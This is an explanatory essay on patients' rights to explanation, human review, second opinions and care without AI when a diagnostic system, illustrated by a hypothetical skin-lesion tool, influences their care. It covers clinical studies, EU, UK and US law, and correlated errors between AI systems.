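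This trial can't show how often patients come to harm, because real models are not wrong half the time. It does show that training alone doesn't protect patients when the advice is bad. So Joan learns little if the hospital answers her complaint by saying that its staff have taken an AI course.

Doctors may also lose skills they no longer practise. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The fall is more striking because the doctors were experienced, but this was not a randomised trial, and differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of it. If the effect is real, it weakens one of the remedies patients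 are most likely to ask for, which is to have a doctor repeat the examination without AI, because that doctor may have become worse at it.

### Software that a clinician could check

American device law gives weight to whether a clinician is able to check a recommendation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals;
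- it displays or analyses medical information;
- it supports a health professional's decision about a patient;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It kept the requirement for independent review, which a developer can meet by explaining in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and what evidence supports it. Software for urgent decisions generally fails this requirement because the clinician has no time for the review. The main change concerns software that offers one recommendation instead of a list. The 2022 guidance treated it as a device, but the FDA now says it won't normally enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

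DermSort fails the first condition, however clear its explanations are. For other software, the test is whether clinicians can review the product's reasoning, and nobody has to show that they do. The exemption therefore shouldn't reassure a patient that anyone did. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives further reason for doubt, because clinicians who were shown an explanation still followed the biased model.

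### Does adding a clinician make the result more accurate?

In several recent experiments, AI alone did better than doctors using AI, though patients tend to assume that a decision is safer if a doctor makes it.

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language model* (2025) tested AMIE, a Google model built for diagnostic reasoning, on 302 difficult published cases. Two clinicians read each case and listed possible diagnoses, first unaided and then with help. One, chosen at random, got search engines and standard references, and the other got those plus AMIE. The clinicians' lists included the right diagnosis 44.4% of the time with search and references alone and 51.7% of the time with AMIE added. AMIE's own list included it 59.1% of the time.

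Everett and colleagues (2025) designed their system to use what both the AI and the clinician knew. Each assessed a case separately, and the AI then wrote a summary of where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians did much better with this system than with ordinary references, and it made no significant difference whether they gave their opinion before or after the AI's.

| Study | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
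|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| AMIE, 2025 | 44% | 52% | 59% |
| Everett and colleagues, 2025 | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Microsoft, very hard cases, 2026 | 36% | Not reported | 83% |
| Microsoft, emergency cases, 2026 | 47% | Not reported | 80% |

The studies scored answers differently, so the figures can be compared only within a row. The difference between 85% and 90% in the study by Everett and colleagues could also be due to chance. But the pattern fits a wider review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which combined 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people alone were better than the AI, perhaps because they could then tell when to ignore it.

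Microsoft's study, published in *Science* in October 2026, has the widest gap. An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes the test. The doctor or the AI starts with a two- or three-sentence description of a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers only what it is asked, and makes up plausible results for tests that the original doctors never ordered. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play five roles, including one that argues against the leading diagnosis and one that objects to expensive tests.

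The final study used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency admissions, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. The article reports no results for physicians working with MAI-DxO, so the study can't show whether a doctor would have improved or worsened its answers.

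The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors. They scored 20% in the earlier version, but The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that they had no textbooks, search engines or colleagues. Even with references, a generalist would normally send such a puzzling patient to a specialist. The journal cases were also all serious enough to publish, so they show little about how often the system would wrongly diagnose a healthy person. The AI also outperformed doctors on the emergency cases, which are closer to ordinary practice.

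OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of reasoning tasks, including real emergency cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). But HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Rao and colleagues in which models were good at naming the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possible diagnoses. Both findings can be true, since a model may be weak at a task and still outperform a tired doctor.

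Whether a human or a machine made a decision therefore isn't enough for a clinic to defend it or a patient to contest it. Joan needs a more specific reason to want a doctor, such as the growth that DermSort didn't take into account. Doctors are no longer the only ones who can ask questions, since MAI-DxO does too, but DermSort doesn't.

*Beyond Benchmarks* proposes using clinicians more selectively. Hospitals would accept AI output when they can predict that the system will succeed, reject it when they can predict that it will fail, and ask for human oversight only in borderline cases. Doctors would not have to approve hundreds of routine results, which is when they are most likely to stop checking carefully. But hospitals would need to know in advance which cases are borderline. Joan's rating might be far from the threshold because the software never received the fact that makes her case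 doubtful.

### When the clinician and the system disagree

If Dr Patel thinks the lesion looks suspicious and DermSort rates it low risk, somebody has to decide what happens next. Pozzi and colleagues examine three policies for handling such disagreements, using an invented patient aged 75 with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of gut bleeding. An AI system with a good record recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor, Parker, would rather give no treatment and watch the patient closely.

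Some philosophers think a doctor should defer to an AI system that is more accurate. Grote and Berens consider a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about a possible skin cancer when both are about equally confident. They suggest that deferring seems reasonable, since developers probably trained and tested the system on the opinions of several experts. Pozzi and colleagues object that the doctor and the AI use different evidence. In their example, the system compares the patient with many similar ones, but the doctor has also heard about the patient's bad experience with blood thinners. A doctor who simply defers also can't give the patient reasons for the treatment.

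The EU AI Act, the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association all call for clinicians to be able to override AI systems. Pozzi and colleagues criticise such rules for not specifying when clinicians should do so. A doctor who dislikes computers could dismiss a correct warning. They illustrate the danger with a 2015 accident at the Alton Towers theme park, where staff overrode a rollercoaster's computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. Clinicians can have the power to override and still use it rarely, so this is an argument for better guidance, not for removing the power.

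Kempt and Nagel's "rule of disagreement" requires a second physician's opinion whenever an AI diagnosis contradicts the first physician's. The two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility. But a patient with a clot in the lung may not be able to wait, and the second doctor may recommend a third treatment. The rule also doesn't help when the doctor and the system agree and are both wrong. Automation bias is most likely to harm Joan in this way, because a doctor who has been swayed by DermSort's rating has no disagreement to report.

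Pozzi and colleagues want the doctor to work out what the disagreement is about, and to accept that both sides may be partly right, rather than follow another fixed rule. Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither side had proposed at first. This approach suits a choice between treatments, where every option carries some risk. It helps less in a clinic that has to process thousands of photographs and needs to know which patients to call back.

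For that clinic, the choice of rule has predictable effects. Suppose DermSort and a dermatologist each catch 90% of cancers and clear 80% of harmless lesions, and their mistakes are unrelated:

| Rule | Cancers caught | Harmless lesions cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Follow either one alone | 90% | 80% |
| Refer if either is worried | 99% | 64% |
| Refer only if both are worried | 81% | 96% |

Referring a patient when either the dermatologist or DermSort flags a lesion makes sense if the next step is an examination or a small biopsy, although it means more appointments for people with harmless lesions. The same rule could be dangerous for Parker's patient, because the treatment can cause bleeding. The rule also depends on the dermatologist judging lesions independently. If the dermatologist always follows DermSort, the two make the same mistakes, and the clinic still catches only 90% of cancers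 while paying for both.

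## Legal rights to an explanation, human review and appeal

Joan's right to an explanation or a new decision depends largely on who discharged her. A lawyer in the EU would check three things in order:

1. Did a clinician have a meaningful part in the decision? If not, Articles 22 and 15(1)(h) of the GDPR apply.
2. If a clinician did, does Annex III of the AI Act list the system's use? If so, Article 86 of that act gives a right to an explanation.
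3. If neither applies, Joan has only the rights that every patient has, such as seeing her records and complaining under national health law.

At Joan's clinic, the booking system might discharge everyone whom DermSort rates low risk, or Dr Patel might sign each discharge.

### When the software decides alone

Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. An automatic discharge like Joan's fits, because she lost an examination for a possible melanoma. Van Kolfschooten argues in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* that a skin lesion diagnosis has significant effects whether it is right or wrong, because later treatment depends on it. On that reasoning, Article 22 would also cover the discharge of a patient with a harmless mole, even though the clinic might reply that this patient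 loses nothing.

The article bans such decisions unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision uses health data, the clinic must also have safeguards and either explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest. The general rule that lets clinics use health data for ordinary care without consent isn't enough, and neither is a ticked box on a registration form.

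A clinic that lets DermSort discharge people by itself may therefore be breaking the law. This is a better argument for Joan than any complaint about accuracy, because she doesn't have to show that the rating was wrong.

If the clinic relies on consent or a contract, Joan can obtain human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a national law, that law must contain its own safeguards, and she would need to look for them there.

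Van Kolfschooten points out that human review comes at the end, when a delayed diagnosis may already have caused harm, and that the GDPR gives no right to a human decision in place of an automated one. A clinic might even use an automated system to handle Joan's challenge unless she also asks for a human to review it. The GDPR gives the clinic a month to respond, and the clinic can extend that deadline, which is another reason for Joan to ask for an examination straight away.

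### When a score counts as the decision

Joan can use *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, to argue that Article 22 applies to her, even though Dr Patel's signature seems to rule it out.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have no way to get an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to.

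Medicine has similar arrangements. If an outside company rated Joan's photograph and her family doctor routinely followed its ratings, the company would arguably have made the decision, and she could demand an explanation from it directly. The same reasoning could apply within one clinic if Dr Patel merely signs off on DermSort's rating.

Joan would find it difficult to prove that Dr Patel simply followed the system. In *SCHUFA*, the evidence was that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. But a careful dermatologist would also agree with a good system in almost all cases, since most lesions are harmless. Joan would therefore need other evidence, such as a log showing whether Dr Patel opened the photograph. European data protection authorities already require the human reviewer to be competent and able to change the decision.

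Van Kolfschooten thinks the ruling makes a broad reading possible, but that whether a clinician's involvement is meaningful will have to be decided case by case. Joan would have a good claim if Dr Patel approved forty ratings without opening a picture, but a poor one if Dr Patel examined the photograph and was wrong.

### What the clinic must explain

Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and the credit company wouldn't properly explain the result.

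The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a list of every step in the calculation would meet that requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

This supports a request from Joan to have DermSort rerun with changed data. A clinic could readily tell her what result DermSort would have given if she were 63 instead of 36. Her photograph is harder to vary because it has no single value to raise or lower, and the court had no reason to consider images. Cropping out the sticker beside her lesion would still vary her data in a way she could understand. She would learn nothing from DermSort's millions of internal numbers, and a statement that it "considered your photograph and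 age" would probably not be detailed enough.

Under the ruling, the company also can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the secret against the person's right and decides how much she may see. An Austrian rule that generally put trade secrets first was incompatible with the GDPR. In medicine the secret usually belongs to the developer, so the clinic may have to get the information from a company that Joan has never dealt with.

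She could write:

> I believe DermSort's rating decided my discharge. If so, please tell me which exception in Article 22 of the GDPR you rely on, and explain under Article 15(1)(h) how the system used my photograph and age and what changes would have altered the result. Please have the decision reconsidered by a dermatologist who has the authority to refer me. If you believe a clinician made the decision, please tell me what they looked at and when.

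The last sentence matters because it makes the clinic say who or what made the decision. If the clinic says Dr Patel did, it should be able to show some evidence of that. If it doesn't answer, or answers poorly, Joan can complain to the data protection authority for free.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the change would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier.

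National governments have been more cautious. In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) set out a compromise that kept the ban with limited exceptions. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a revised text also restated the individual's right in the recitals, the explanatory notes that precede a law. The compromise loosened the contract exception by letting a company call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This matters more to banks than to clinics, which would still have to meet the separate condition for health data.

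Patients have more reason to watch a less prominent part of the package, which would clarify when an organisation may treat a request as excessive because of the person's "abusive intention". Patients can currently request their data in order to sue, as the Court of Justice confirmed in the dental records case. If the clause is loosely worded, hospitals could use it to call such requests abusive.

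None of this is law yet. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks can begin once the European Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). That should come in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

### Article 86 of the AI Act

If Dr Patel really did make the decision, Joan may still be able to use Article 86 of the AI Act. The official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, gives people a right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision is based on the system's output and significantly affects the person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

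The AI Act's right to explanation doesn't require a decision to be based solely on AI, so it can still apply when a clinician is involved. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) describes this as the right's main value, since it could cover systems that only advise. But the right applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, and it provides only an explanation, without requiring anyone to review the case.

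| Medical use | In Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Ranking patients in an emergency department | Yes |
| Prioritising ambulance calls | Yes |
| Deciding for a public authority who is eligible for home care | Yes |
| Assessing risk or setting prices for health insurance | Yes |
| Ranking patients for a donated liver | Arguable, since they have already qualified for the service |
| Reading scans, or warning ward staff of sepsis | No |
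| Rating Joan's lesion | Almost certainly not |

The EU AI Act's right to an explanation applies only to systems listed in Annex III, and most medical AI is not on that list. The act instead treats it as high-risk under Annex I, as a medical device, and only if an outside body must assess it before sale. A patient can therefore have a right under the act to an explanation when AI helps set her place in an emergency queue, but not when AI misses a tumour on her scan.

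Joan could argue that a public clinic used DermSort to decide whether she was eligible for a dermatology appointment. The clinic would answer that DermSort assesses lesions, not patients' entitlement to care, and the developer's declared purpose for the tool would probably support that answer.

AlgoSoc also worries about exemptions for systems in Annex III that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work for a human assessment. A developer could be tempted to describe a triage tool that way. But the exemptions don't apply to systems that profile people, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's health, so the danger is smaller in medicine than it looks.

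### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Regulation 2026/1744, published in July 2026, postponed much of the AI Act. The rules for high-risk AI now start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

The delay does not seem to apply to Article 86. The new dates concern sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so going by the wording, it has applied since the general starting date of 2 August 2026.

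A hospital could reasonably argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, because the article that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in Chapter III, section 1, which is delayed until then. The duties to keep logs and give hospitals instructions are also delayed, and a hospital would need both to write a good explanation. Joan's side could reply that lawmakers chose which sections to postpone and did not postpone the right to an explanation, and that a hospital can describe a system's role in a decision without logs or instructions. The reply seems slightly stronger, but until a court or regulator settles the point, a patient in an emergency department should request an explanation and expect the hospital to dispute it.

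Under a grace period, systems of a type and model lawfully on the market before the relevant date can avoid the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes their design. A hospital might claim that the grace period also covers Article 86.

Fewer of the AI Act's requirements could apply directly to medical devices under the reform of device law that the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025. Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, lists looser classification for some devices and an end to fixed five-year recertification. The proposal would also move devices to section B of the act's Annex I, where Regulation 2026/1744 has already put machinery. Only a few articles of the act apply directly to products in that section, and the rest of the requirements have to come through the product's own legislation. Article 86 already gives Joan no right to an explanation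 of DermSort's rating. Under the proposal, she could also lose the logs and supervision records that she would use as evidence.

The Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026), and the governments must still agree.

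### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Companies can now make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. The old restrictions still apply to decisions based on health data. To automate these, a British clinic needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority.

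If DermSort discharged Joan on its own, the clinic would have to tell her about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. If Dr Patel signed the discharge, Joan would have to show that there was no "meaningful human involvement". The act requires the clinic to consider how far profiling produced the decision, which brings British law close to *SCHUFA*, though that ruling doesn't bind British courts. But ministers can make regulations declaring that particular kinds of involvement are or aren't meaningful, and a regulation that accepted a quick signature would end Joan's claim.

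### The United States

No federal statute gives American patients a general right to have a person review an AI decision. Patients have much stronger rights against insurers. When most private health plans refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, they must offer an internal appeal, followed by an independent external review whose result binds the insurer. Joan can't use this process because no insurer refused to cover her care.

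Several states have created rights to challenge automated decisions, and health care mostly falls through their exemptions.

Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, comes closest to what Joan needs. It lets people question the result of profiling, learn the reason for it, review the data and, if the data were wrong, have the decision re-evaluated. But it exempts the state's own health records and health information protected by HIPAA, so a Minnesotan could perhaps use it against a skin-checking app but not against a clinic.

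California's new rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027 and mention health care. Under their sensible definition of human involvement, the person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. For many decisions, a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it offers an appeal to such a person. But the underlying privacy law excludes medical information covered by HIPAA or the state's medical confidentiality law, and it doesn't apply to public or non-profit hospitals.

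Colorado's 2024 AI Act included a right to appeal adverse decisions in health care and other areas, with human review where technically feasible. It exempted HIPAA-covered providers for AI recommendations that a clinician must act to implement and that are not "high risk". In 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start to June 2026 while it debated a replacement, so anyone relying on the act has to check which version is in force.

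### How Medicaid recipients defeated a formula

The most successful American challenges have relied on the Constitution, which forbids the government to take away a benefit without due process. *K.W. v. Armstrong* involved about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, paid for their care at home and in the community, and a formula set each person's budget. In 2011 many budgets fell, and the notices people received didn't explain why.

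The state at first withheld the formula as a trade secret. Recipients sued in 2012 with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, and the court made the state disclose the formula, which was a spreadsheet. Experts found that its designers had discarded about two-thirds of the historical records because of errors and gaps, and built the formula from the rest. In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process, and that the state's notices and appeals gave people too little help to challenge their budgets. The state later agreed to develop a new system.

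Home care recipients in Arkansas also went to court and stopped the state from using an algorithm that had cut their hours. They won because the state had adopted it without proper public notice, but the lawsuit also uncovered a coding mistake that affected people with cerebral palsy.

These cases support Ploug and Holm's view that information makes a challenge effective. An individual appeal in Idaho could at most have raised one person's budget, and without the formula nobody could have shown that the whole method was unsound. Unlike Joan, the plaintiffs also had a legal entitlement to the benefit, a government opponent, and thousands of people in the same position to share the cost of experts. The Supreme Court held in *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) that private nursing homes were not acting for the state when they discharged or transferred Medicaid patients, so Joan could not bring a due-process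 claim against a private clinic. Even against a public clinic, she would have to identify an entitlement that the discharge took away.

| | DermSort discharges Joan alone | Dr Patel signs the discharge |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies; may make the discharge unlawful | Only if the review wasn't meaningful |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Explanation of how the system used her data | Only if Article 22 applies |
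| AI Act, Article 86 | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Human intervention and a right to contest | Only without meaningful human involvement |
| US state laws | Exemptions exclude most clinics | Exemptions exclude most clinics |
| US due process | Not against a private clinic | Not against a private clinic |

### Should patients have a right of their own?

The table's two columns show the best argument for a new right. Joan's lesion, photograph and rating are the same in both, but a doctor's signature can remove most of her European rights. This encourages a clinic that wants to avoid Article 22 to add a doctor to the process, but gives it little reason to allow that doctor time to think about the case.

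Van Kolfschooten adds that existing patient rights don't fill the gap. Patients can refuse a procedure on their own body, but that doesn't entitle them to a human decision or an alternative without AI. She wants courts to interpret Article 22 in light of medical ethics, as a step towards a specific EU right not to be subject to automated medical decisions. Data protection law is useful here because it has independent authorities, and many hospitals have a data protection officer. The law also encourages developers to build rights into their products. For example, an insulin pump could record which meal or activity led to a dose and let the patient ask about it.

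One serious objection is that informed consent is already a stronger right in some respects, because courts have spent decades defining it and hospitals have procedures for it. Another is that the EU has limited power over how countries organise health care. A third is that human review can give a bad decision false authority. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians followed a biased model even when heat maps should have revealed the bias. Van Kolfschooten accepts this problem, which affects any right whose main remedy is human review.

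Critics may also worry that clinics would receive too many requests for review. In the invented figures used earlier, DermSort clears 6,675 of every 10,000 people and refers 3,325. If 2% of those cleared asked for a review, the clinic would have about 134 more people to examine, an increase of 4%. That extra work seems reasonable for a disease in which delay can kill, though a busier service might have to give priority to patients who can point to something the system missed.

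A right limited to AI would also exclude patients whom a tired doctor misjudged, and Ploug and Holm would let patients contest those diagnoses too. For AI, Article 86 already has a workable trigger, a decision taken "on the basis of the output" of an AI system, and lawmakers could extend it to medical devices with a short amendment. They would also have to add a review by someone who sees the patient's own evidence, with a deadline that suits the disease, since a month is too long for a suspected melanoma.

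## Obtaining a second opinion, a review or care without AI

Joan can ask for another opinion on her lesion the day her letter arrives, without first winning a legal argument. Whom she asks will affect how soon she gets an answer, how independent it is of DermSort's rating, and whether it can get her an appointment.

| Route | Speed | Independence | Power to change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same clinician again | Often days | Low, unless the patient brings new facts | Full |
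| Another clinician who hasn't seen the AI result | Days to weeks; sometimes hours in hospital | Free of the AI's influence, but may make some of the same mistakes | Full if they can refer or treat, otherwise advice only |
| Another AI system | Minutes | Unknown until somebody compares the two systems' mistakes | None until a clinician acts on it |
| Refusing AI from the start | Depends on the queue for a clinician | Complete | Prevents an AI result but can't correct one |
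| Hospital complaint | Weeks or months | Low, because the hospital investigates itself | May bring an apology, an appointment or a new policy |
| Outside body | Usually months; days for urgent insurance appeals | High | Some can bind an insurer; many only make recommendations |

Going back to Dr Patel is quick, and worth doing if Joan has new information, such as the growth of the lesion. Doctors are often reluctant to give up a diagnosis, but they can reconsider, whereas DermSort always gives the same rating for the same photograph and age.

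A clinician who hasn't seen the rating is a better choice, since people tend to agree with AI advice they have already read. Joan could write:

> My lesion has grown. Please arrange for a dermatologist to examine it, and please don't show them DermSort's rating until they have recorded their own opinion.

A second opinion from a doctor often changes or refines the diagnosis. Van Such and colleagues (2017) studied 286 patients whom primary care clinicians had referred to the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The final diagnosis was distinctly different for 21% of them, exactly the same for 12%, and a refined version of the original for the rest. Many of these were probably difficult cases, so a second opinion on an ordinary mole should change the diagnosis less often.

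A complaint is too slow a way to find a melanoma, though it may get the clinic to change its threshold.

### Can another AI give the second opinion?

Ploug and Holm argue that patients whose diagnosis involves AI should have a right to a second opinion, which need not come from a doctor. They base this on people's right to protect themselves against harm. Regulation can't make AI diagnosis perfectly accurate, so some diagnoses will harm patients. Patients who refuse AI avoid its mistakes but lose its benefits. A second opinion lets them keep the benefits and still catch a mistake. Ploug and Holm also want the health service to have a duty to arrange the second opinion, because merely allowing patients to look for one would not be enough.

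Ploug and Holm would accept a second opinion from an AI, partly because automation bias and loss of skill may make an independent human opinion harder to find. An AI opinion would also take less staff time. A doctor, however, can explain a diagnosis, and patients may trust a doctor more. Ploug and Holm suggest offering patients the choice, but they think later evidence could justify offering only the AI.

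The second system has to be "substantially independent" of the first, but they don't specify what that requires. DermSort's invented figures show how much independence can affect the number of missed cancers a second system finds. Among 10,000 people, DermSort misses 25 of 500 cancers. Suppose the clinic runs a rival system on everyone DermSort cleared, and that this system also misses 5% of cancers and clears 70% of healthy people. If the two systems' mistakes are unrelated, the rival finds about 24 of the 25 missed cancers. If it repeats 60% of DermSort's misses, it finds only 10.

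| | Unrelated mistakes | Rival repeats 60% of DermSort's misses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers that the rival finds | About 24 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Cancers that both systems miss | About 1 | 15 |
| Healthy people flagged for each extra cancer found | 84 | 200 |
| Joan's risk after both systems clear her | 1 in 785 | 1 in 66 |

Joan's risks are based on the assumptions that she had a 20% chance of cancer to begin with and that the systems' false alarms are unrelated. After DermSort's rating alone, her risk was 1 in 57. A second "low risk" rating from a system that misses mostly the same cancers would lower that risk very little.

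The rival system's published sensitivity is 95% whether or not it misses the same cancers as the first system, so Joan can't use that figure to judge whether their errors are independent. Someone has to run both systems on the same patients and count the cancers that both miss.

Kim, Garg and colleagues made a similar comparison of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The 60% measures how often wrong answers matched, which is different from the share of misses in the DermSort example. Still, these results are a reason to doubt that asking two leading chatbots amounts to getting two opinions.

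Salim and colleagues (2020) ran three commercial AI systems on mammograms from 8,805 Swedish women, 739 of whom had breast cancer. The best system caught 81.9% of the cancers and the other two about 67%. The researchers also combined readers, counting a mammogram as suspicious if either one flagged it. The best system and the first radiologist together caught 88.6%, and no other combination they tried, human or AI, caught more. The radiologists caught only about 37% of the cancers that this system missed, even though they had read the mammograms without AI and its results couldn't have influenced them. A radiologist who already knew the system's answer might add even less.

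Two skin systems are likely to make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on the same public collection of photographs, or if the same dermatologists labelled both training sets. A second system is also unlikely to correct DermSort if the clinic sends it the same blurred photograph, with the same sticker and no mention of growth. If the clinic offers Joan an AI second opinion, she should ask for a new photograph and a system that takes her history into account.

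### Patients who ask a chatbot

Many people already get a second opinion from a chatbot. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health or wellness.

A study by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, suggests that people can fail to benefit from a chatbot's medical knowledge. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants used one of three language models, and the rest used their usual methods at home. When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. Neither result was better than that of participants without the models. Participants often left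 out details the model needed or didn't pick the right suggestion from those it gave. Newer models are stronger, but lack of medical knowledge wasn't the main problem in this study.

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions, on 60 cases that clinicians had written, each in 16 versions. It recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. In borderline cases, it was much more likely to recommend less urgent care if the description included a friend or relative playing down the symptoms. A patient who starts by telling a chatbot that the clinic found her lesion "low risk" could influence it in the same way.

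Joan should therefore describe the lesion and its growth first, and mention the rating later, if at all. She should also be more cautious about reassurance from the chatbot than about a warning, because a mistaken warning would take up an afternoon at the dermatologist, while reassurance would leave her with a growing lesion that nobody has examined.

### Refusing AI

Ploug and Holm have also defended a right to be diagnosed by physicians alone, based mainly on patients' interests as citizens. A patient may object to the role AI is coming to play in society even if the system at their own clinic is accurate. Ploug and Holm would let that patient refuse AI diagnosis if the objection is rational and rests on reasons suitable for public debate. They pair this with a right to be offered AI where it is likely to do better than a process involving a human, even if nobody can explain its diagnosis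 as a doctor would.

Other patients have more practical reasons to refuse. Smith and Ives (2025) surveyed 42 people in the UK for *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*. One respondent, a dermatologist, wrote that much of the AI in the field was "not fit for skin of colour". A dark-skinned patient who refused such a system could be making a sound medical decision.

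A clinic's obligations in response are less clear. In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) argue that a patient's claim depends on which alternatives are feasible. They distinguish keeping AI out of one's care from requiring the hospital to run a separate service without it. A patient has a strong claim that her doctor shouldn't enter her records into an outside company's language model, because the doctor can simply leave them out. She has a weaker claim to extra staff and a parallel set of procedures. Temsah and colleagues want doctors to find out exactly what the patient objects to, explain which uses she can avoid and how that would affect her care, and record what they agree.

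This works well for a note-taking tool, which a doctor can switch off, but less well when the hospital decides whether an alternative exists. A clinic that cut its dermatologists' hours after buying DermSort could truthfully tell Joan that care without AI was no longer feasible. For a decision as serious as a cancer referral, the clinic should keep enough dermatologist time for patients who refuse AI. It will need those dermatologists anyway for second opinions and for days when the software fails.

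Refusing AI can mean a longer wait for the patient. If Joan had refused DermSort, she would have joined the queue for a dermatologist without a rating that could move her forward. Suppose 500 of the clinic's 10,000 patients refused. About 25 of them would have cancer, and DermSort would have flagged about 24 of those. If people who refuse wait longer than people the system flags, those 24 would face a delay, while the one whose cancer DermSort would have missed would avoid a false reassurance.

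Other patients would wait longer too. DermSort would have sent about 166 of the 500 to a dermatologist anyway, so seeing all of them would take 334 more appointments, an increase of 10%. Refusal may also make the software harder to improve. If dark-skinned patients refuse more often because a system works badly for them, its developer may have fewer of their cases to learn from.

### Appeals against American insurers

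Few figures exist on how often patients challenge an AI diagnosis, but American insurers must report many of the appeals they receive. These appeals are about whether an insurer will pay for care that a doctor has recommended. They reveal little about how often AI misdiagnoses people, but they show how many patients use a right to appeal.

Medicare is the public insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. Many get their coverage through private Medicare Advantage plans. The research group KFF found that in 2024, the latest year with published federal figures, these plans fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for advance approval, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the plans fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals they appealed.

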